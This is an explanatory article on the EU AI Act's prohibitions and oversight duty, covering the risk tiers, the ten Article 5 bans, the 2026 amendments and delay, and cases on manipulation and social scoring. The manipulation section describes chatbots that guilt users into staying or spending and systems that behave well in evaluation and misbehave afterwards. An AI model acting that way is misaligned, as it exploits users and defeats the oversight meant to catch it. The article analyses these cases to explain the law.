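# Prohibited AI practices and mandatory human oversight in AI law

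## What are prohibited AI practices and mandatory human oversight?

Prohibited AI practices are uses of artificial intelligence that a law forbids outright, such as building a face database from photographs scraped off the internet. Mandatory human oversight is a legal duty to make sure a person can understand, monitor, overrule and stop an AI system while it is in use. Some AI laws contain both, and the fullest example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission (the EU's executive) proposed the Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, adding two prohibitions and postponing the oversight duty.

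The amended wording appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act applies to companies anywhere that put AI systems on the EU market, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems built solely for scientific research.

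### Bright lines and standards

Lawyers distinguish two ways of writing a rule, and traffic law has both. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a bright-line rule, which depends on a stated fact and leaves little to judge case by case. Drivers know in advance what they may do, and a roadside camera can enforce the limit. But the limit fits some cases poorly, since it forbids driving at 52 on an empty road at noon and allows driving at 48 past a school in fog.

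"Drive with care" is a standard. A police officer, and then a judge, usually decides what was reasonable in the case at hand, so the standard covers someone who drives carelessly in fog. But nobody can be quite sure what it requires until a court has ruled, and two judges may disagree about the same drive.

The AI Act's prohibitions are the closest it comes to fixed rules, such as speed limits. Its human oversight duty is more like a general standard, such as "drive with care", because oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. Both comparisons are rough, and several of the prohibitions also contain standards.

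### Risk tiers, providers and deployers

The Act sorts AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, describes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** Article 5 prohibits these practices.
- **High risk.** These systems are lawful only if they meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, among others.
- **Limited risk.** The main duty is openness, for example telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or labelling a deepfake.
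- **Minimal or no risk.** The Act adds no specific duties here.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models that underlie products such as chatbots.

A system's risk level depends on its purpose, so the same technology can fall under more than one level. Software that infers emotions from faces is prohibited in offices and classrooms and high-risk in most other places. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, most systems that fall under an exception to a prohibition are high-risk. These systems therefore usually require human oversight.

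Duties fall mainly on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system, except for private, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants and a hospital uses it to recruit nurses, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The hospital would take on the provider's duties if it put its own name on the tool or substantially modified it.

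A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The listed uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, rating creditworthiness and examining asylum claims.

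A provider may treat a system listed in Annex III as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares a file for someone else to assess. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. Cooley, another law firm, notes that the Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement in 2026 and that the Parliament and the member states refused. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they process personal data automatically to evaluate someone's traits or behaviour.

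Under Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed there, or is itself such a product, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The listed laws cover medical devices, lifts and toys, among other products. Since the 2026 amendments, software that only assists users or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Cars, aircraft, trains and, since the amendments, machinery are in a separate part of the annex. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly, and the EU is to write corresponding requirements into the rules for each sector.

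### The ten prohibitions

Article 5(1) identifies each prohibited practice by a letter. The 2026 additions sit between (b) and (c), hence their double letters.

| Letter | What Article 5(1) forbids |
|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people into decisions that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to steer them into significant harm |
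| (ba) | Generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent |
| (bb) | Generating child sexual abuse material |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
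| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage |
| (f) | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation |
| (h) | Real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public spaces, outside three listed purposes |

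Remote biometric identification, in (h), means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. The European Commission lists nine prohibitions because it treats (ba) and (bb) as one, while material written before the amendments lists eight.

Nine of the ten bans cover selling or supplying a system as well as using it, so they can apply to both providers and deployers. The exception, (h), covers only use, so a company may sell live facial recognition to a police force that is rarely allowed to use it.

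Some of these bans are more clear-cut than others. The ban on face scraping is close to a fixed rule. It depends on where the images came from, what they are for and whether the collection targeted particular people, so respecting websites' opt-out signals does not exempt a scraper. The ban on manipulation requires much more judgment. An authority must decide whether a technique "appreciably" impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and whether the resulting harm was "significant", and both are questions of degree. The Bundesnetzagentur describes Article 5 in the way lawyers describe standards rather than fixed rules, telling companies that it "requires a case-by-case assessment" and that a practice is prohibited only if it meets every condition of the ban in question.

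The Commission published long guidelines on interpreting the first eight prohibitions on 4 February 2025, two days after those bans began to apply. The guidelines offer some help but are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 5 means.

### The oversight duty

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, including by disregarding or reversing an output or stopping the system. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

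A prohibition bans a use regardless of safeguards, whereas the oversight duty forbids a use only when no capable person oversees it. For example, a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition cannot make the practice lawful by having a trained manager review every result. Once the oversight duty applies, the same call centre may let software rank its job applicants, provided that someone competent can overrule the system and that it meets the other high-risk requirements.

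Three of the bans, (ba), (bb) and (h), depend partly on safeguards. Many image generators can be made to produce the material described in (ba) and (bb), though nobody built them for it. The provider of such a system breaks the law only if that outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. Under (h), police may use live identification for certain searches and threats if national law allows it and a court or independent authority has approved the use, normally in advance.

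### The timetable and the 2026 delay

The Act's rules take effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus on AI moved several of the dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including openness duties for new chatbots and deepfake tools |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions (ba) and (bb) |
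| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including human oversight, for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

For their first six months, the original bans applied without the Act's penalties. The European Commission confirmed in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the two new bans took effect on schedule.

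The AI Act's oversight duty does not yet apply to anyone. As of December 2026, an employer in the EU may use recruitment software without appointing an overseer under Article 26, and the software's provider need not have designed it for human oversight. Two narrower, related rules are already in force. Police may not make a decision with adverse legal effect on a person based solely on a live identification match. And under Article 4, providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills to use AI in an informed way. The 2026 amendments weakened this second rule, which previously required companies to ensure, as best they could, that staff reached a sufficient level.

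The main reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. A technical standard is a document by a standards body that sets out how a product can meet a legal requirement. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirement it covers. Without one, each provider has to work out alone what a phrase such as "effectively overseen" means for a screen layout or a stop button, and risks guessing wrong.

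The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023. They missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The first technical standard for high-risk systems, which concerns quality management in the companies that provide AI, came out only in October 2026, after the duties would have begun under the old timetable. The other standards were still in development.

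The European Union gave two further grounds for the delay in the recitals, the numbered reasons that open an EU law. Member states had been slow to set up the national authorities that would supervise the rules, and keeping the original date risked significantly increasing compliance costs. Cooley reports that both industry and member states had raised these concerns. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and the Council of member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have started.

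In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and makes the requirements for high-risk systems too demanding, and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and mostly gave Brussels more time. She has a point about human oversight, because the Digital Omnibus on AI changed when Articles 14 and 26 apply but not their wording. Her verdict seems too harsh for the whole package, though, because the two new bans and the removal of machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements are substantive changes.

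The new dates also affect systems already on sale. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, further units of the same type and model are exempt from the high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on the market for years with no duty of human oversight. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The prohibitions apply to all systems, regardless of when they were first sold.

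## Why ban some uses of AI outright?

Most safety law sets conditions. A manufacturer may sell a lift, for example, once it passes inspection. A ban rests on the judgement that no condition would be enough. According to *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the law denies market access when the risks seem too high for risk-reducing measures.

Supporters of banning some uses of AI outright give both moral and practical reasons. These reasons do not all support the same bans, and some would justify a longer list than the EU adopted.

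### Moral arguments

The argument from dignity is that some rights must not be traded for benefits, however large, and that some uses of AI violate those rights even when they work as intended. Regulating case by case largely means weighing benefits against harms. On this view, that is the wrong procedure for these uses, and the law should forbid them.

EU law supports the first premise. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares human dignity inviolable and allows limits on other rights only if they leave the "essence" of the right intact. The second premise needs a separate defence for each use. The EDPB-EDPS *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) offers one for crime prediction. It was issued by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. They objected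 to a computer classifying people's future behaviour "independent of one's own free will". They wrote that police and courts would come to depend on the computer's output and that the person concerned would become an object.

But dignity is a vague idea, which the AI Act mentions several times and never defines. Someone can believe that dignity is inviolable and still doubt that a risk score violates it, since insurers have long classified drivers by their expected behaviour. The exceptions in Article 5 also weaken the argument. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), they are usually justified by balancing the harm to fundamental rights against important public interests, and a right that can be outweighed is not inviolable. The argument fits the ban on generating child sexual abuse material much better, because the exceptions to that ban, for criminal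 investigators and people testing a system's safeguards, serve the same children as the ban.

Another argument for bans is that some harms cannot be undone. People can replace a stolen password but not their face, and no compensation makes others forget a fake sexual image. Fines and damages, the usual remedies when regulation fails, come after the harm. On this view, the law should ban such practices first, because a legislature can repeal a mistaken ban but a regulator cannot undo the harm from a practice it wrongly allowed. The EDPB-EDPS opinion applies this reasoning to remote biometric identification, which the two bodies thought would have an "irreversible, severe effect" on people's expectation of anonymity in public.

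The asymmetry is real, but a ban can also cause irreversible harm, for example if it keeps police from finding an abducted child in time. Searches for abducted people are one of the purposes for which the Act allows live identification. The argument also doesn't apply to every banned practice. An employer can switch off emotion recognition and delete its records, although an employee who lost a promotion because of it may never get it back.

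Surveillance can also do harm without anybody misusing it. On this argument, people who know that a camera may identify them avoid lawful activities such as demonstrations because the system is there, whether or not anyone runs a search that day. Only a general ban can remove that effect, because under case-by-case review, a person deciding whether to attend a protest does not know which searches a judge will later refuse. The heads of the two data protection bodies told Computer Weekly and other media that remote biometric identification "means the end of anonymity" in public places.

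They asserted this deterrent effect without citing any study that measured it, so its size is uncertain. If they are right, the Act bans too little. The EDPB-EDPS opinion warned that identifying protesters from recordings would also deter people, and that private security cameras threaten privacy as much as police cameras do. Article 5(1)(h) covers neither, so the cameras and the software can stay in place.

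### What regulators know

Regulators depend heavily on developers to tell them how a system was trained, where it fails and what it would cost to change. A developer seeking approval has reason to play down the failures and exaggerate the costs. Where a wrong approval would do grave harm, a ban that an authority can enforce without understanding the system is safer. In 2021 the EDPB-EDPS opinion described the effects of AI on individuals and society as "to a large extent, unexperienced".

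But a legislature that cannot judge a technology is also badly placed to decide that nobody should ever use it. The argument for banning what legislators cannot judge is strongest where an outsider can recognise the practice without inspecting the software, as with a face database scraped from the web. It is weak for manipulation, because an authority has to find out how the technique affected people's decisions.

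### The economics of rules and standards

A clear rule may also be cheaper than a general standard. *Rules Versus Standards*, the classic analysis by the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow (1992), distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or authority applies it. Rules usually cost more to write because somebody has to study the problem in advance. Standards cost more to use because each person has to guess what they require and each adjudicator has to work it out.

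A little algebra shows when the extra drafting pays off. Let *R* be the cost of writing a rule and *S* the cost of writing a standard. Let *r* and *s* be the cost of applying each of them to one case, including legal advice and enforcement. Over *n* cases the rule is cheaper if

*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, which means *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Lawmakers could ban emotion recognition at work, or they could set a standard that allows it "where reasonable". Suppose, using invented figures, that the ban costs €20 million to research and negotiate and the standard costs €2 million. Under the ban, each employer who considers the software spends €1,000 to learn that it is prohibited. Under the standard, the employer and the authority together spend €10,000 per case on advice, tests and hearings. The ban costs €18 million more to write but saves €9,000 per employer, so it is cheaper overall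 once more than 2,000 employers consider the software, and the EU has far more employers than that.

This calculation leaves out mistakes. If the ban also blocks useful applications worth €4,000 per employer on average, and wrong decisions under the standard cost €1,000, the saving falls to €6,000 and the break-even point rises to 3,000 employers. If the ban's mistakes cost at least €9,000 more per employer than the standard's, the ban never breaks even, however many employers it covers. Rules therefore suit cases that are alike as well as frequent. Many employers would buy similar software to watch staff in similar ways, and doubts about whether the software can read emotions at all apply in most cases. Medical and safety uses are different, and the EU exempted them.

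Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. A small firm without a lawyer may guess what "reasonable" means.

None of this shows that the clear rule should be a ban. A rule that "an employer may infer emotions after informing staff in writing" would be about as easy to apply as a ban. Economics can support settling the question in advance, but the case for a ban has to rest on the moral arguments or on an estimate that the harm outweighs the benefit in nearly every case. Some of the Act's bans are also not rules in Kaplow's sense. The ban on manipulation leaves its key terms to be settled afterwards. That may be sensible because manipulative designs vary so much, but it loses most of the advantage of settling the question in advance.

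### How the EU made its list

The last argument for bans is political. Case-by-case decisions give companies and police forces repeated chances to ask for leniency, and the few who gain from an exemption usually lobby harder than the many who each lose a little privacy. For example, the EDPB-EDPS opinion argues that the number of suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify running live identification continuously. Supporters conclude that legislators should settle the matter once, in public. But the lobbying can move to the drafting stage, as it did with Article 5.

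The effort to ban some uses of AI in Europe began with a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission asked to write ethics guidelines. Klöver and Fanta interviewed several of them for *No red lines*. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, said he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the task of defining "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their draft ruled out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face, and AI systems that operate covertly.

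According to Metzinger, industry members pressed the group to delete the term. The guidelines of April 2019 contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and referred to "tensions" to be weighed up. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC gave a similar account and named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Half the experts came from companies or their associations, and four were specialists in ethics. Metzinger and Pachl were both on the losing side, so their account of who was responsible deserves some caution, but the published text confirms that the words are missing. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on passages that were left out of the guidelines.

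Metzinger nevertheless considered the guidelines the best in the world. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that only the next Commission could realistically draw convincing red lines. The new Commission's first step disappointed him. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) recounts that a leaked draft of the 2020 White Paper, a policy paper preparing the law, contained a moratorium on facial recognition, which the Commission removed before publication. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

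Article 5 of the bill of 21 April 2021 proposed bans on harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live remote biometric identification by police. These bans applied only under narrow conditions. The ban on manipulation, for instance, required intent. Two months later the EDPB-EDPS opinion warned that such limits could make Article 5 "meaningless in practice". The two bodies wanted to ban all social scoring, all automated recognition of people in public spaces, biometric sorting by traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, crime prediction, and most emotion recognition.

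The European Parliament took up much of this. Two committees backed a longer list in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (2023). Live identification remained contentious until the final week, and the dispute centred on the centre-right European People's Party, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Parliament then negotiated with the member states and reached a deal in December 2023. The table shows which practices each text would forbid.

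| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities | If physical or psychological harm is likely | Yes | If significant harm is likely |
| Social scoring | By public authorities | Yes | By anyone, under conditions |
| Live remote biometric identification in public | By police, with exceptions | Yes | By police, with exceptions |
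| Remote biometric identification from recordings | No | Yes, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | No, but limits on police use |
| Crime prediction | No | If based on profiling, location or past offences | If based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Emotion recognition | No | In policing, border control, work and education | At work and in education |
| Biometric sorting by sensitive traits | No | Yes, including gender and citizenship | Yes, for a shorter list of traits |
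| Untargeted scraping of faces | No | Yes | Yes |

The Parliament doubled the number of bans but did not get most of what it wanted on policing. Its summary of the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the purposes for which police may still use live identification, including preventing a specific and present terrorist threat and finding suspects in listed crimes such as murder and armed robbery. The ban on manipulation became broader in one respect, because it no longer requires intent. The final wording, which *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) translates into formal logic, covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour.

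Two of Metzinger's four examples, citizen scoring and facial identification, came back as bans in the Act, though the ban on facial identification was weakened. The Act's transparency duties cover disguised AI, and autonomous weapons are outside its scope. The bans have been more stable since they became law. The 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk duties but left all eight bans in force. Political resolve only partly explains this, since the bans, unlike the high-risk duties, did not depend on the missing technical standards.

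### Objections and replies

Critics object that bans catch harmless uses and miss harmful ones. A developer who wants to help blind people recognise faces is barred from building a database by scraping facial images indiscriminately, whatever the benefit. But a shopping centre that runs live facial recognition on its customers falls outside Article 5(1)(h), which covers only use for law enforcement.

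The usual reply is that the bans are narrower than they look and that other laws fill some of the gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that Article 5 forbids practices rather than technologies, and that a practice it permits may still violate data protection law. The legislators took particular care over the scope of the two bans of 2026. Recital 12 of the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI lists what remains lawful, including cartoonish depictions, virtual try-on tools that people have consented to, medical images, and the development of image-generating capabilities as such.

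A ban with exceptions written in advance is still a rule, but a more complicated one. To learn what a one-sentence ban means, a company has to read Recital 12, which fills a whole page of the Official Journal. Phrases such as "reasonable and adequate" safeguards also bring back the case-by-case judgement that a ban was supposed to avoid. In the 2026 bans, the EU mostly chose to catch fewer harmless uses rather than keep the law simple.

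A list of specific bans can also become outdated. Less than two years after the Act entered into force, the European Union had to amend Article 5 because apps that generate intimate images had spread since the Act was adopted. A general ban on AI that "seriously violates human dignity" might have covered those apps from the start, but it would have been unclear what else it covered. Two features of the Act reduce this problem. The Commission must keep the list under review, and the bans can apply to newer technology, such as AI agents (an example from the Future of Privacy Forum), because they describe what a system does and not how it works. Even after a review, however, a new ban needs the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

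A third complaint is that bans deter innovation. Fines for a prohibited practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a cautious firm may avoid even lawful work close to the line. Defenders answer that the Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Kaplow's analysis supports their side on the clearer bans, since a firm that knows where the line is can work right up to it, but weakens it on the vaguer ones. For example, a company designing a persuasive shopping assistant cannot know in advance which nudges an authority will call manipulation.

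In Recital 14 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union answers part of this complaint. It concedes that the 2026 bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, then defends them much as a court would test them. It argues that the bans have a basis in law and protect other people's rights, including dignity, privacy and the rights of the child. It calls them "closely tailored" because the ban on intimate material covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented, and applies only where the AI increases the nudity or explicitness. Providers of systems not intended for such material need only take reasonable and adequate precautions. The EU concludes that the bans are proportionate and leave the essence of both freedoms intact.

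The reasoning is compatible with the argument from dignity, since even a ban that protects an inviolable right restricts somebody's freedom and needs a justification. It is sound but incomplete, because the recital does not explain why a milder measure, such as treating these generators as high-risk, would have failed. It also concerns only the two newest bans.

The hardest objection to answer is that the Act contains no test for what makes a risk unacceptable. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* traces the risk levels to an abstract assessment by the legislators. The Commission spoke of a "clear threat" to people's safety, livelihoods and rights when it proposed the law, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), but threats to rights also make a system high-risk. *Considering Fundamental Rights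 in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a sliding scale on which a greater risk to a fundamental right puts a system at a higher risk level, but such a scale does not fix where the top level begins. No stated principle explains why the Act forbids emotion recognition in an office but allows it at a border, where people have even less power to refuse.

One reply is that case-by-case regulation also lacks a clear test of acceptable risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, examined the requirement in the Commission's bill that providers reduce the risks of high-risk systems "as far as possible". They found it unworkable if read narrowly, because it set no point at which a provider could stop. They preferred a test of reasonableness, with detailed guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected.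 Replacing the bans with high-risk duties would therefore leave thousands of companies, rather than legislators, to judge which risks are acceptable, each for its own product. Criminal law also lists offences without a formula for what counts as one. This defends the legislators' right to choose, but it does not make their choices consistent and gives them little guidance on which practice to ban next.

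## When are manipulation and social scoring banned?

The first three prohibitions in Article 5(1) cover manipulation, exploitation and social scoring. Each applies only if a practice meets all of its conditions. In its guidelines, the European Commission advises authorities to read the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines.

| | (a) Manipulation | (b) Exploitation | (c) Social scoring |
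|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Evaluates or classifies people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits |
| What must follow | Distorted behaviour and a decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Distorted behaviour | Worse treatment that is in an unrelated context, unjustified or disproportionate |
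| Harm required | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None beyond the worse treatment |

### Manipulation and deception

The ban on manipulation applies only if the technique is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, terms the Act does not define. The usual examples of subliminal techniques are images shown too briefly to notice and messages hidden under other sounds. The civil liberties group Liberties argued in *Maximizing Fundamental Rights Protections in the AI Act* (2025) that the term should also cover influence whose existence or effects people do not notice. The Commission took a similar position in its guidelines a few weeks later. The broader definition matters for chatbots because users consciously read every word but may not notice how the conversation is influencing them.

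Purposefully manipulative techniques exploit biases or moments of weakness, for example by playing background sounds that make people anxious. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. The Commission reads "purposefully" to include manipulation that nobody intended, so the ban can apply when a system learns to manipulate from its training data or because manipulative answers earned better ratings during training. The Commission also mentions systems that behave well during evaluation and misbehave afterwards, if significant harm is likely. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors usually fall outside the ban if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive fields such as health and elections.

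The technique must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. Here the Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which an authority need only show that a practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. For AI, the authority would usually consider an average member of the targeted group, but it may consider a particular individual if the system tailors its messages to each person. The ban also protects people who notice the influence but cannot resist it.

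The distortion must lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, so someone who would have bought the product anyway does not count. The decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm to that person or someone else. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it builds up. Bruises are normally too minor to count as significant harm, but a system that encourages self-harm meets the threshold.

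The ban also depends on whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if some users will predictably follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, and the provider has taken no suitable precautions, even though it wanted to make people healthier. But the provider is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in their life that it could not have known about.

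### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but an authority does not have to show that the system impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that the people this provision protects already have a reduced capacity to make such decisions. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and software that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

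The 2021 bill protected people only on grounds of age or disability. The Future of Privacy Forum credits the European Parliament with adding social and economic situations, but a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2021) already included them. This category covers people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, and can cover temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt. It does not cover indirect signs of wealth, such as the model of someone's phone.

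Unintended bias does not automatically count as exploitation either. A company may still break the law if it does nothing despite knowing that its system unlawfully discriminates against poor people and is likely to cause them significant harm.

The Commission leaves out loneliness because anyone can experience it. A company that exploits lonely people may still fall under the ban on manipulation.

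### A companion chatbot that presses lonely users to spend

Suppose a free companion app makes its money from virtual gifts. The company has designed a goodnight reply for users who have mentioned having no friends, in which the chatbot says it will be alone all night unless they buy it a present.

The plea is probably a purposefully manipulative technique, since it uses guilt on someone who is trying to leave. Real apps use similar methods to keep people talking. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user in 1,200 short chats across six popular companion apps and say goodbye at the end of each. The apps responded with a manipulative tactic 37% of the time, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that there was more to tell them. One of the six apps never did so, which suggests that such replies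 are avoidable.

De Freitas and colleagues also found evidence of distorted behaviour. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. But the experiments measured engagement, not spending, and the participants represented the general public rather than lonely people. An authority would therefore want the company's own data. If users who received the plea spent three times as much as similar users who did not, that would be good evidence that the plea distorted their behaviour and that many of the purchases would not otherwise have happened.

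The case then depends on whether the harm is significant. A user who spends €10 a month has not suffered significant harm, but one who loses €6,000 of savings in half a year probably has. The authority can act before anyone loses that much if such losses are reasonably likely. It cannot add up a million losses of €10 to show significant harm, because the Commission wants the effect on each individual to be significant.

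Psychological harm could also determine whether a system is banned. The Commission describes two companion apps that imitate human emotion to keep users engaged. It considers one banned because it makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, but not the other, because it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The descriptions differ more in the apps' results than in their design, so a developer cannot easily tell which one it is building.

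The ban on exploitation gives most of these users no extra protection, because loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities it covers. It could apply if the app targeted lonely teenagers, older people, people with a long-term mental illness or people in debt.

Telling users that they are talking to AI would help the company only a little. The Commission accepts that such notices make deception less likely but believes that some techniques can still distort behaviour despite them. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, is more sceptical, citing evidence that AI labels can deepen users' trust.

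### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) concerns AI systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time", using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted traits. The Commission reads most of these terms broadly, so social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and a score can be a number, a ranking or a label.

The reference to time excludes a single rating based on one specific situation. Liberties wanted the Commission to disregard the phrase, so that a system used for a day would be treated the same as one used for a year. The Commission kept it as a condition but warned against using it to get around the ban. Passengers' star ratings of drivers are also outside the ban, unless an AI system combines them with other information to score people and the scoring meets all the conditions.

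For the ban to apply, the score must lead to worse treatment or be capable of doing so. Picking someone out for an extra inspection is enough, even if it does them no damage. The score need not be the only cause. If it played a sufficiently important part in a decision, an organisation cannot escape the ban by having an employee approve that decision. Rewards can count too, because they leave everyone else worse off by comparison.

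Worse treatment breaks the law if it takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or if it is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. The Commission gives the example of a city that withdraws benefits from "less trustworthy" residents, partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

*Comments on the European Proposal for the AI Regulation* (2021), from the European standards body ETSI, shows that the 2021 bill banned social scoring only when it was done by public authorities or on their behalf, and only when it rated people's "trustworthiness". The EDPB and EDPS objected that private companies, such as social media and cloud providers, could also process vast amounts of personal data and score people. The final text dropped both restrictions, so the ban can apply to a life insurer that sets premiums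 using unrelated spending data from a customer's bank, or to a private credit agency that judges home loan applicants by irrelevant personal characteristics.

Ordinary credit scoring remains lawful. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) distinguishes it from social scoring because lenders analyse financial flows, whereas social scoring draws on behaviour from many parts of life. Some credit scoring systems also analyse applicants' social networks, which blurs this distinction. However, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders to use information from social networks when they assess whether a consumer can repay.

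The Commission also allows a car insurer to charge more when a device in the car shows that the customer speeds, provided the increase is proportionate. An online shop may likewise offer faster returns to customers who rarely send things back. The Commission is less convincing when it allows authorities to use refugees' "behavioural compliance" in a camp for decisions about their employment. It calls this information relevant without explaining how obeying camp rules predicts whether someone can do a job.

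### A welfare office that scores claimants for fraud

Suppose a city's welfare office buys software that gives each of its 20,000 housing benefit claimants a fraud score. The software uses two years of data on their income, rent and household size, but also their spouse's nationality, their social media posts and their performance at work. The office sends inspectors to the 500 people with the highest scores and suspends their payments in the meantime.

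The software must first count as AI, meaning that it infers how to produce its results. A model trained on past fraud cases does, but a simple points table that officials wrote by hand might not. The other conditions are easier to meet, since the software evaluates people using their behaviour and traits over two years, and its scores lead to inspections and lost income. Inspectors make the final decision about fraud, but the scores determine whom they visit and whose payments stop.

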